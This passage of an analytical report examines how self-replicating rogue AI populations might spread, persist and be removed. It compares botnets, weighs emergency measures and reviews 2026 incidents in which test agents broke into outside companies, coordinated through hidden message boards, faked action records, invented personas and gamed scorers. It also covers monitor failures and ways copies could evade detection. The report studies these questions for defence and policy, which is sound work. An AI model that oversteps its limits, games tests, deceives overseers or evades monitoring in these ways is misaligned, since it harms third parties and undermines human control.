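N₀ is the number of copies at the start. The population grows if b is larger than d and shrinks if b is smaller. When it grows, its doubling time is 0.693 / (b − d) days.

Zhou and Freeman expect a population of small models on household devices to take days to double. If it doubles in three days when nobody removes copies, b is 0.693 / 3, or about 23% a day. The table shows how different removal rates would affect the population.

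| Removed per day | Average life of a copy | New copies each one makes in its life | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 days | 2.3 | Doubles every 5 days |
| 20% | 5 days | 1.2 | Doubles every 22 days |
| 25% | 4 days | 0.9 | Halves every 37 days |
| 50% | 2 days | 0.5 | Halves every 2.6 days |

The population of copies spreads only if the average copy lasts longer than about four days and eight hours, which is how long it takes to make one replacement. Near that threshold, a small improvement in detection determines whether the population spreads or dies out.

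Removing copies only slightly faster than they appear still leaves time for a lot of damage. If people removed 25% of the copies a day, a population of 100,000 would take about 20 months to shrink to a single copy. If each copy did $10 of damage a day, the total damage would be about $53 million. At a removal rate of 50% a day, the same decline would take about six weeks and the damage would be $3.7 million.

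Luck matters when there are few copies. If people remove only 20% a day, the population grows on average, but a single copy and all its descendants will still die out 87% of the time (the chance is d / b). Ten copies will die out 24% of the time, and a hundred will almost never die out. An early takedown is therefore much more likely to end the spread than a late one, although anyone who still has the weights can try again.

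Real removal rates also change as the population does. Grey and Segerie worry that the copies best at evading detection will crowd out the rest, and we can illustrate this with the same numbers. Suppose people remove 25% of most copies each day but only 15% of a few that hide well, and those few pass on whatever makes them hard to find. If 100 of the first 10,000 copies hide well, the total falls to about 6,700 after a month, and responders may well think they are winning. After two months the total is about 16,000, and four-fifths of those copies hide well.

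The people removing copies can also run out of time. If they can remove at most 1,000 copies a day, they will shrink any population below about 4,300, but a larger one will keep growing. Automated removal would raise that threshold, but somebody has to build it beforehand.

### How many copies the hardware can hold

No population can keep doubling for long, because it runs out of machines to break into or money to rent them. The usual way to model this is to slow the growth as the population approaches a ceiling, K:

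dN/dt = b × N × (1 − N/K) − d × N

If b is larger than d, the population settles at K × (1 − d/b). With a three-day doubling time and 20% removed each day, it would settle at about 13% of the ceiling. With 10% removed, it would settle at about 57%.

Past botnets, networks of computers that criminals have hijacked, give some idea of K for stolen devices. Kimwolf, the network of television boxes and routers that Zhou and Freeman used for comparison, had more than two million machines. Conficker, a worm that began spreading among Windows computers in late 2008, was larger. eWeek reported that in October 2009 the group tracking it counted more than 7 million infected internet addresses.

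For rented hardware, K depends on income. The table assumes that a population earns $100 million a year from fraud and other work, and that each large model costs $582 a day to run, as in the earlier break-even calculation. It converts all hardware into H100 equivalents so that the rows are comparable. The estimates are rough, and the one for ordinary computers is little more than a guess.

| Hardware | Assumption | Copies at the ceiling | Equivalent in H100 processors |
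|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million television boxes | 15 boxes per copy | 133,000 | 40 |
| 7 million television boxes | 15 boxes per copy | 467,000 | 140 |
| 7 million ordinary computers | One in ten can run a copy, at 5 tokens per second | 700,000 | 2,700 |
| Rented servers | $100 million a year | 470 | 3,800 |

The number of copies is a poor guide to what a population can do. The 470 rented copies would have far more computing power than the 467,000 on television boxes, and each could run a much better model. If 20% of copies were removed each day, the larger television-box network would settle at a size with about as much computing power as 19 processors, which together rent for $57 an hour.

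Income also limits the population's size. Two copies that defraud the same victims or bid for the same freelance job don't earn twice as much as one. As the population grows, the average copy earns less, until it only just covers its costs and growth stops. The copies could raise this limit by finding new ways to earn. Cheaper processors or more efficient small models would also raise it, even if the copies did nothing. Making their own chips would raise it much further, but that requires factories.

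A system that funds and hosts itself has no off switch, so the correction time in the earlier formula no longer has an upper limit. The harm rate still has one, at least for harm such as fraud that grows with the number of copies. But the calculation doesn't limit the harm that a single copy could cause, such as by helping somebody make a pathogen.

### Takedowns in practice

Cloud companies can look for accounts that share a payment card, a wallet or a pattern of use, and close them all at once. Freezing a payment account is slower because it has no effect until the next bill is due.

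Spreading across many hosts makes a complete takedown much harder. Suppose 1,000 copies run on 50 hosts, 20 on each, and every host has a 90% chance of removing its copies within a week of receiving a complaint. The chance that all 50 do so is about 0.5%. On average, five hosts will fail to act, leaving 100 copies. If those double every three days, there will be 1,000 again in about ten days. To do better, the hosts would have to act at nearly the same time and then refuse the same customer when it came back under another name.

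Patching, which means installing a software update that fixes a security flaw, lowers b by closing the way in, but it doesn't remove copies that are already inside. Before Conficker appeared, Microsoft had released an emergency patch for the flaw the worm exploited, according to eWeek, but millions of computers were infected anyway because their owners hadn't installed the patch.

The best botnet takedowns have used the botnet's own controls. The operators of Emotet, a criminal network used mainly to deliver other malicious software, controlled it through servers they ran. In January 2021 police from eight countries seized control of those servers, and that April they used them to send infected computers an update that deleted the botnet's software, without anyone having to visit the victims. Even so, criminals began rebuilding the network that November, less than a year after the seizure.

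Security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group in response to the Conficker worm. The group took over the web addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions. According to SecurityWeek's summary of the group's *Lessons Learned* (2010), its greatest success was stopping the worm's author from using the botnet to do more damage, and its greatest failure was not fully cleaning the infected machines, which may never have been realistic. At least four million addresses were still trying to connect at the time.

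The Register's *Conficker's 6m strong botnet confounds security probes* (2010) gives some of the reasons Conficker was hard to remove. Companies would disappear from the list of infected networks and return days or weeks later, probably because they had restored their files from infected backups. Microsoft's removal tool had worked against other infections, but Conficker disabled security updates on the machines it infected. The result was what the article called a "stable pool" of about six million machines, as happens when new infections roughly balance removals.

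In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found nearly a million machines still infected six years after defenders took over the botnet's control addresses, even though the attackers had abandoned it. If each IP address represents roughly one machine, the number of infected machines halved about every two years between 2009 and 2015, a net decline of about 0.1% a day. If people removed copies that slowly, the populations in the first table would grow at almost their full speed.

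An AI worm might be easier to find than Conficker, a small program that most owners never noticed, because a television box running part of a language model would probably become very slow. But an AI worm would be harder to stop in another respect. The Working Group could leave millions of Conficker infections in place because the machines did little without their author's orders, whereas cutting off the author wouldn't neutralise copies that plan for themselves. People would have to remove the infections, which the Working Group failed to do.

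### Clusters that nobody knows about

Besides using stolen devices and ordinary cloud accounts, an AI population with money could pay people to buy graphics cards in shops, or set up a company that looks like an AI start-up and rents space in a data centre. Some sellers and hosts ask their customers few questions. An eight-processor server uses roughly as much electricity as a home car charger, so a few in an office building wouldn't attract much attention.

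*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which Clymer, Wijk and Barnes published on METR's website in November 2024, considers this kind of future in some detail. Vermeer (2025) cites it in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* as an example of a scenario in which an AI system copies itself onto computers around the world and coordinates the copies over the internet.

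The persistence condition also applies to hidden clusters, but with much lower rates of both spread and removal. Setting up a cluster takes weeks or months, because somebody has to find premises, buy equipment and plug it in. If the number of clusters doubled every six months, authorities would have to close about 12 in every 100 each month just to stop the number from growing. That would be manageable if each raid helped them find the next cluster, but very hard if the clusters used separate suppliers, wallets and human helpers, as well-organised criminal and insurgent groups do, so that raiding one didn't reveal any others.

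A larger population is easier to detect. A hundred clusters need a hundred sets of helpers, any of whom might talk, and large purchases of processors are easier to notice than small ones. Governments could also require sellers to identify the buyers of new chips, but they would have much more trouble with processors that people already own and with countries that didn't cooperate. It therefore seems fairly likely that authorities could keep such a population small, but that they couldn't be sure of finding all of it.

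Responders would also take time to agree on what they were looking for, as participants did in the exercises Smith and colleagues describe. A police force asked to raid an office in another country will want to know whether it is dealing with an AI system, a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

### Whether weak copies would matter

Researchers who warn of a point of no return think an open-weight model that could earn enough to keep running and avoid detection would take the world past it. Shutting down the major cloud companies wouldn't be enough, because one copy could remain on a private computer and spread again later. Even if the number of copies stopped growing, they might persist like a virus that a country has given up trying to eliminate. The most worried researchers also expect selection among the copies to push them, over time, towards taking power from people.

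The usual reply builds on Leike's expectation that a runaway model would fall behind newer ones, which companies could use for defence. Suppose a company trains a new model on 100,000 processors in three months. A runaway population with the equivalent of 3,800 processors would need more than six years to do the same training, and by then its model would be far out of date. It would also earn nothing from its processors during those years.

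That calculation is right about training, but its conclusion is probably too strong. The population wouldn't have to train anything if it could download a better open-weight model every few months, as any hobbyist can. It would still trail the strongest closed models, but the gap would stay roughly constant instead of growing. Switching models is risky for an agent with aims of its own, since the new model might not share them. A population that kept replacing its models might gradually come to do something quite different, or become harmless.

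Competition would also reduce the population's income. *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, an essay about an economy full of AI agents, argues that a lone agent couldn't support itself because any firm could start a new AI worker for less than the lone agent needs to keep running. Crime wouldn't support it either, because cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would use the same technology with more resources and better connections. The argument is persuasive for agents that pay for their computing, but much less so for a worm that steals it, and the same essay calls adaptive AI worms "basically bound to happen".

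Disagreement about defence is harder to settle. Optimists expect the strongest models to find and fix flaws until weaker models can't get in anywhere that matters. Owners of expensive processors have a strong reason to do this, since they can't sell time on a busy server if someone is stealing it. But a hospital with old software and two overworked technicians may not install the fixes for years, and the owner of a cheap television box may never install them. Attackers also use other people's machines for free, while defenders pay for everything. A worm only has to beat the security of a few million neglected machines, not the best AI model, and Conficker did that without AI.

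If the optimists are right about the important targets, the likely result is a chronic crime problem, serious but one that rich countries could live with. A population of copies that stole $100 million a year through fraud would take $2 billion over 20 years. The harm would be greater if the copies sold their services to people with larger plans or stole access to stronger models, which copies skilled at stealing passwords might well do.

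Surviving copies could also make a pause in AI development riskier. Governments might want AI companies to slow down or stop for a while, perhaps because the newest models had proved dangerous. While companies keep improving their models, as they do today, a runaway population would fall further behind or, at best, stay the same distance behind. During a pause it could catch up, and defenders would have to face it without better models of their own. Governments able to enforce a pause could presumably also restrict the supply of processors to runaway copies, but they would probably miss some.

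Many critics of the scenario still think it worth testing whether models can replicate. The tests are concrete, and a model that can't rent a server or repair its own installation is unlikely to manage subtler things, such as corrupting the work of the company that runs it. The critics fear those subtler things more, because companies give millions of AI agents access to sensitive systems, so the agents don't have to escape to get it. METR also studies more than replication. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), it researches both autonomous abilities and the automation of AI development, and aims to find better predictors of loss of control in general.

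### What governments could do as a last resort

Vermeer asked what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, about a much more dangerous system. The paper assumes that an AI has spread around the world or soon will, that it can survive without human maintainers, and that it threatens a catastrophe. It considers three measures that might work globally and leaves out local ones, such as cutting power to a data centre.

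The most drastic option is to set off nuclear weapons at high altitude, though nobody can know how well this would work without trying it. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can induce a damaging voltage in electronics below, about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna where the pulse is strongest. But a windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse tenfold, and many data centres are similar to that. A single explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

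The pulses would also cripple power grids and much of what people would need to fight any remaining AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and fire back. Vermeer concludes that the conditions for using this option are extremely unlikely to be met.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent but might be even harder to achieve. Vermeer examines three ways to do it:

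- **Stopping the routing of traffic.** The large networks that form the internet's backbone would have to withdraw their routes at almost the same moment. Many of them are outside the United States.
- **Disabling the address book.** Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers that help computers turn website names into numerical addresses, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but software that already had the numbers wouldn't need to look anything up.
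- **Disconnecting the cables.** The world has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Closing the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would find another way through.

Banks, hospitals, traffic control and armed forces all rely on the internet, so a long shutdown would do enormous damage. The shutdown would lower b, perhaps to almost nothing, but leave existing copies where they were. People would have to find and remove those copies without using the internet to coordinate. Any copies they missed could start spreading again when the connections came back.

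Vermeer's last option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the processing power, which in effect lowers K. A "hunter/killer" AI would raise d by breaking into infected machines and deleting copies of the rogue AI. It could use whole data centres, which would give it a real advantage over a rogue system that had to find hardware wherever it could. But vermin would slow down everybody's computers, and a hunter/killer independent enough to win might itself be difficult to control. Vermeer rates these tools as relatively more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative.

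None of these measures would be a sensible response to a few hundred thousand copies committing fraud from television boxes. A government that shut down the internet to stop them would do far more harm than they could. There is a wide gap between closing accounts one at a time and taking measures that might wreck the economy. Vermeer recommends filling it before a crisis by agreeing with other countries and companies on local and regional responses that they could carry out quickly together.

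## AI systems that reached outside their tests, and what stopped them

No real incident has yet called for measures like these. Between December 2025 and September 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on real computers during training or testing, but the agents ran on hardware that their developers or testers controlled and paid for. These incidents are still the best evidence of how correction works outside a laboratory, and the correction often went badly.

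### What the agents did

The earliest disclosure came in December 2025, when researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent they were training had used some of their graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency without being asked. It had also opened a connection from one of their cloud servers to an outside computer. The cloud's firewall issued alerts, and the researchers at first suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder. They traced the activity to the agent only by matching the alerts to the times when it was running code. Because the agent was mining on their own servers, they could end the mining by stopping the training run.

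OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents that were supposed to work alone noticed one another's activity on a server that supplied software packages. They used the server as a message board by writing messages as folder names. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how to trick the automated scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most agents already had the correct answer, and that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they were trying to get past.

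Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the four Claude incidents to an internet connection mistakenly left open in a test environment built by a partner company, Irregular. The prompts had told Claude it had no internet access. Each agent had to find hidden text on a fictional company's computer. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 each lost contact with its intended target and broke into other organisations' machines while looking for it.

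The UK's AI Security Institute had given its agents internet access on purpose. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer rejected the code.

Meta and Google have confirmed similar events. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

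The table covers the incidents that the organisations have described in most detail. All dates are in 2026.

| Incident | When | Who noticed | What ended it | What the agents left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | Many runs ended, then Hugging Face cut off access | Keys and code that other agents later used |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, in August | The run used up its token budget | Weakened settings on a victim's machine |
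| Claude Opus 4.7 | April or later | Anthropic, on 24 July | The target stopped responding | Altered and deleted user records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April or later | PyPI's security systems, within about an hour; Anthropic, on 24 July | The session timed out | A security company's stolen credentials |
| Claude research model | April or later | Anthropic, on 24 July | The agent stopped by itself | A remote-control script on a victim's machine |
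| AI Security Institute's tests | 25–28 July | The institute, on 28 July | The institute ended all the runs | Accounts and files on GitHub |

### How people found out

Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, only because OpenAI had just disclosed its own. Within a day, it found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. The search missed a set of runs with internet access, so Anthropic found the January incident only in August, while gathering records for METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. That is fairly good evidence that its records don't contain a worse case, but no other developer has described a search on that scale.

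A language model that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts picked out a pattern that revealed the intrusion, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that directed the worm in Anthropic's replication experiment, and ran it on its own machines.

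Even then, Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it. On 17 July, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. Identifying the source took about a week from the day Hugging Face cut off access, as long as the players in RAND's exercises had to wait.

OpenAI already used AI monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it hadn't applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. The estimate is plausible, but the alert would have helped only if the team had acted on it, and OpenAI's responders had let the test continue after the alert in June.

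Anthropic's results suggest that a monitor reading the models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. A newer monitor that checks actions before they happen caught these behaviours reliably. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company now uses such a monitor to block an attempted escape, end the task and alert a person. The correction time is close to zero for the attempts it recognises.

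### Runs that ended by themselves

The AI Security Institute terminated every run and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert, the quickest correction among these cases. An agent had triggered the alert by sending data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. By then the unauthorised activity had been going on for up to three days. The institute had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran, so an agent that avoided Tor might have gone undetected for longer.

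The attack on Hugging Face ended almost a week before OpenAI shut its agents down in the last stage of the incident. METR found that a large share of the agents' runs stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, but couldn't establish why. These included the runs of the attack's main coordinators, and activity fell sharply. Hugging Face removed the remaining agents' access on 13 July, before OpenAI knew about the attack.

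Nobody intervened during the runs in the Claude incidents, which lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. Two of the four incidents ended when the agent ran out of resources: session time in the Mythos 5 case and the token budget in the January one. These limits strengthen the dependence argument, though Leike's version leaves them out. A developer pays for a limited run, so an agent eventually stops even when nobody has noticed a problem.

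The agent in the January incident was active for at most 34 hours, but Anthropic took about seven months to find out. If the agent had been able to pay for its own computing, with no fixed budget to run out, and had continued until somebody noticed, it would have run for roughly 5,000 hours, or about 150 times as long.

The research model was the only one that stopped because of what it had learned. It recognised the name of a real company and declared the company off limits. When Anthropic reran that moment many times, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. But a model that has persuaded itself to continue once may well do it again, in which case it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which of these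 is closer to the truth.

Instructions were also an unreliable way to stop an agent. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted targets into the Mythos 5 run, the model stopped immediately 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read. When three turns had passed since the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time. Disconnecting an agent, by contrast, doesn't depend on how the agent interprets anything.

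### Access that outlived the agents

The agents that attacked Hugging Face each ran for a limited time, but what they learned and stole lasted longer. When OpenAI rebuilt the compromised package server in early July, it incidentally erased a message board that agents had used. The leaders handling the response didn't understand how important the board was, and by 8 July agents had built another. OpenAI had trained the model mainly responsible for the attack while agents were using the earlier board, and found that unauthorised communication became more common during that training. Erasing the board therefore probably didn't remove the model's tendency to communicate without authorisation.

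On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found a stolen digital key, along with code for using it, in a storage area that earlier agents had left readable. The key let them issue themselves administrator credentials whenever they needed them, so they didn't have to keep a hidden program running. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI then rebuilt much of the affected system.

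Some of the material was on other companies' computers. OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had entered four accounts on four outside services during the attack, using one to relay traffic and another to store data. OpenAI could stop its models without anyone's permission, but it needed outside help to clean up the material on those services. The AI Security Institute likewise had to work with GitHub to remove what an agent had left there, including public offers to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts. Agents in later runs had already found and used them.

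These cases show why the last stage of correction, confirming that it worked, is hard. People can verify that every run has ended and still miss a password that the next agent will find. In each case, the next agent existed because somebody started another test, but a population of self-hosting agents could start new agents itself.

### What the agents were trying to do

None of these agents seems to have been trying to survive. The strongest evidence comes from the early version of Opus 4.6. It accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's testing software kept the run going. It tried to quit seven more times, and between attempts it kept looking for a solution, which led it into somebody else's computer. When Anthropic reran the research model's task from just after its target had disappeared and gave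 it a proper way to quit, the model did so within four turns every time.

METR found that some of OpenAI's agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that other agents could learn about the scorer. Several crashed or ended their own runs this way. Agents with plenty of time left looked for others that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed them to take part.

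This is reassuring about the individual agents, but less so about the group. The agent that started the main message board named a successor, which took over much of the organising. Other agents set up programs to send information back to the board after the agents themselves had gone. The project could therefore survive the loss of any one member, even though no agent had tried to make itself or its copies last.

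A few agents objected, but they did not stop the attack. Some left the board after deciding the attack was unethical, and some at times took destructive action to stop others from moving private data. One agent paused over whether it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but carried on after another agent posted "GO". METR estimates that over 90% of the 533 agents established on the board when the attack began quickly joined it.

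Mythos 5 came closest to showing the skills that a self-funding agent would need, but it struggled. To upload a package to PyPI, it needed an account, which required an email address, and the first email providers it tried required a phone number. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number and tried to use credentials for online payment services, but failed to get any money. It then got past the identity checks by finding a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. The checks delayed it considerably, with about 1,300 actions between its decision to upload the package and the upload.

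Some agents also concealed what they had done. About 7% of the OpenAI transcripts METR examined contained faked records of the agents' actions. The fakes METR found were small tests meant to fool the automated scorer, not the staff. In the AI Security Institute's case, after an agent's malicious code was challenged in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

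### Unauthorised deployments inside companies

An agent could try to keep running without leaving its developer's computers, by secretly starting another run there without permission. In 2026, METR studied agents that work inside AI companies and concluded that they could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments, but expected these to fail once people investigated.

OpenAI's incident fits both parts of that conclusion. The company's agents attacked its internal systems for days before an alert on 19 July led anyone to stop them. That day the agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and created their own programs on it, which responders removed early on 20 July. Once responders understood what was happening, they could end the runs, revoke the accounts, rebuild the machines and restrict access to the weights. The agents could not prevent any of this from inside OpenAI's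 systems, and they left traces in its records that an investigator could follow.

Investigation is a useful limit on these systems only if somebody does it properly. After the main shutdown, OpenAI took six days to find one remaining version of the model, which was receiving little traffic. Nothing suggests that this version was hiding. A small deployment disguised as ordinary research could plausibly last longer, particularly at a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once.

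But the company would still own the hardware. An unauthorised run takes processors away from other work, needs access to the weights and stops if engineers rebuild the machine. The agent would have to avoid suspicion indefinitely, because the company could stop the run once it became suspicious.

### Evidence about a system that resists

These incidents support the first half of the dependence argument fairly well. Even careless developers, some of whom learned of an attack months later, still controlled the agents' computers, weights and budgets. Every shutdown they attempted eventually worked. The damage was also far smaller than agents with that much access could have done, although this was in large part because the agents had narrow aims.

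One of METR's investigators is more pessimistic in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one we get. The reason to worry is that the agents combined several skills useful for self-hosting, such as breaking into well-defended systems, using outside machines as relays and passing work to successors. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had also documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, leaving test environments or faking results.

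The test conditions probably made such behaviour more common than it would be in ordinary use. The organisations had switched off safeguards against hacking, and many tasks were broken or impossible. OpenAI later found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT service. That result may not apply to open-weight models, because whoever runs one can leave those protections out.

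The ease of these shutdowns is weak evidence of how easy it would be to shut down a system that was trying to survive. The agents didn't resist, so the shutdowns didn't test whether resistance would work. The agents also spent their effort on hidden answers and scoring rules instead of moving weights, renting servers or earning an income, so the incidents don't show how hard those steps would have been. An agent with the same skills and a different aim might have used the five and a half hours between OpenAI's final alert and its first shutdowns to prepare a place to run elsewhere. It might equally have failed to reach the weights, or been detected trying to move such a large file.

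The record is also biased towards agents that were easy to catch, because an agent that hid well would be less likely to appear in it. Most of the recorded agents made little effort to hide from the people running them, and many wrote down their plans in plain language.

Researchers could narrow this uncertainty by rerunning real incidents under changed conditions, as Anthropic did with its reminders and exit commands. For example, they could tell a model in a simulated cluster that a shutdown was coming and see whether it tried to stop the shutdown. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR's team had six days on site at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, but could not query the model that had led the attack.

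## Keeping power, chips and machines working without people

Any agent that escaped its developer would still rely on people to fuel power stations, replace failed disks and make processors. AI systems pass Cotra's test of self-sufficiency if they could keep copying themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

The word "indefinitely" makes the test very hard to pass. Cotra suggests that the systems could for a while fit more copies on the same chips by making their code more efficient or by distilling themselves (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one). When those savings ran out, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new buildings and power stations, all while repairing what they already had. To last for centuries, they would also need substitutes for scarce materials and protection against rare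 disasters, such as geomagnetic storms caused by the sun, which can damage power grids.

The systems would have to start with the chips, factories and robots that exist on the day people die, so capability alone isn't enough. Suppose an AI model could direct robots to do every job at a power station, but the utility owns six robots and employs 300 people. If those people died, the model would probably lose power before it could build more robots. Cotra sees the test's dependence on deployment as a strength, and expects companies to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years, since AI companies adopt technology quickly and could take over the work of suppliers that don't. This is plausible for chip design and data centres, but less so for mines and electric utilities,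 which keep equipment for decades.

In a later essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the first point at which machines could produce anything at all in an industry without people, even if they did the work badly. No major industry has reached it. Combine harvesters, for example, would sit idle if nobody could do farm work. Self-sufficient AI needs adequacy across the whole chain that makes and powers AI systems, and that chain must also produce parts at least as fast as they wear out.

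### What would stop first

In *When the zombies take over how long till the electricity fails*, Una, an engineer, answers a question about zombies with one of the clearer accounts of an unattended power grid, going through the North American system one type of plant at a time. The middle column of the table gives Una's estimates, except for the backup generator figure, which comes from National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013). The last column is a rough guess at how long each would last if AI systems could work the controls over a network but had no robots. It is based partly on what Una says human operators could do with some warning.

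| Equipment | With nobody there | With AI systems at the controls but no robots |
|---|---|---|
| Coal plants | Most shut down within 12–18 hours | About a day, until the bunkers that feed the burners are empty |
| Gas plants | 1–3 days, as pipelines lose pressure | Days to weeks, until something in the pipeline system breaks |
| Nuclear plants | A few days to a week | Perhaps a year, until they need new fuel |
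| Hydroelectric plants | Days to weeks | Months or years, until an essential part fails |
| Diesel backup generators | 1–2 days | 1–2 days, until the tanks are empty |
| The North American grid | Mostly dark within 24 hours | Small sections might last much longer |

Without people, coal plants fail early because somebody has to push coal onto a conveyor with a bulldozer and operators have to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours. An AI system could respond to many of the alarms, but it couldn't drive an ordinary bulldozer.

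The grid fails sooner than most of its plants because supply has to match demand at every moment. When one plant drops out, the others slow down under the extra load, and automatic equipment disconnects more plants and lines to protect them. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, the grid's frequency fell below 59.4 hertz (normally 60) before operators could disconnect enough customers, as Crump recounts in *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (2022).

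When Una wrote, some time after the blackout of August 2003, coal supplied about half of US electricity. It now supplies much less, and gas, wind and solar supply more. Without people, the grid would probably still fail within days, because gas plants need pipeline pressure and most wind and solar farms disconnect when the grid fails. The main exception is a microgrid, a small local network with its own solar panels, batteries and automatic controls. National Geographic estimates that one could run by itself for days, weeks or possibly years.

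Most data centres would therefore stop within about three days, after one day on the grid and up to two on diesel generators. Many would stop sooner. National Geographic puts the failure rate of backup generators at 40%, and a hall full of AI processors overheats within minutes if the cooling stops.

Essential services can also fail when they lose only some of their staff. According to *Models for managing the impact of an epidemic* (2015), a water treatment plant needs about 90% of its workers to keep running, and a refinery has to shut down if it loses 30%. Nobody seems to know the equivalent figure for electricity, which *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics* lists as a question for future research.

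*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* describes how a severe pandemic could bring the grid down over several weeks. Utilities would have too few staff to repair storm damage, so small blackouts would accumulate until power stations shut down. There would also be too few people to restart them. Fuel extraction, water and communications would then fail, and nobody could deliver the spare parts needed to repair the grid.

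### How long the chips would last

If the AI systems had solved the power problem, for example with a data centre beside a hydroelectric dam and enough robots to maintain both, they could keep running for years without new chips. If 5% of the remaining processors failed each year, half would still work after about 13 years. At 10% a year, this would fall to six and a half years, and at 20%, to three. These rates are assumptions, and a real rate would probably rise as the equipment aged. If the rate stayed at 10%, a site that started with 100,000 processors would still have about 1,000 after 44 years, enough to run 125 copies of a large model if each copy needed eight processors.

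The parts around the processors would probably fail before the processors do. Fans, pumps, disks and power supplies all wear out, and one broken valve can stop a cooling system. Robots could take parts from dead servers, but this would only delay the problem.

AI systems that survived this way would still fail Cotra's test, because the number of copies would eventually shrink. To make more, they would need a chip plant, which uses extremely pure water, special gases and chemicals, and many kinds of complex machines. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on wafers, and it buys parts from suppliers in many countries. The systems would have to run all of these businesses or find simpler ways to make chips that were good enough.

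### Forecasts decades apart

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. In their conversation, published in the magazine Asterisk, Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's scepticism comes largely from reporting on robots that worked well but spread slowly. About six years before the conversation, Lee wrote about Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. They seemed useful and needed no major breakthrough, so Lee expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profit margins have slowed their spread. Waymo's self-driving taxis also work, but Lee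 expects that building enough of them and getting permission to run them will take years.

These examples are good evidence about how quickly robots spread while people design, build and repair them, but weaker evidence about the period Cotra's forecast depends on, when AI systems do most of the engineering. Cotra expects AI's general intelligence to increase greatly while companies automate software and physical work in parallel.

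### Hands that wear out

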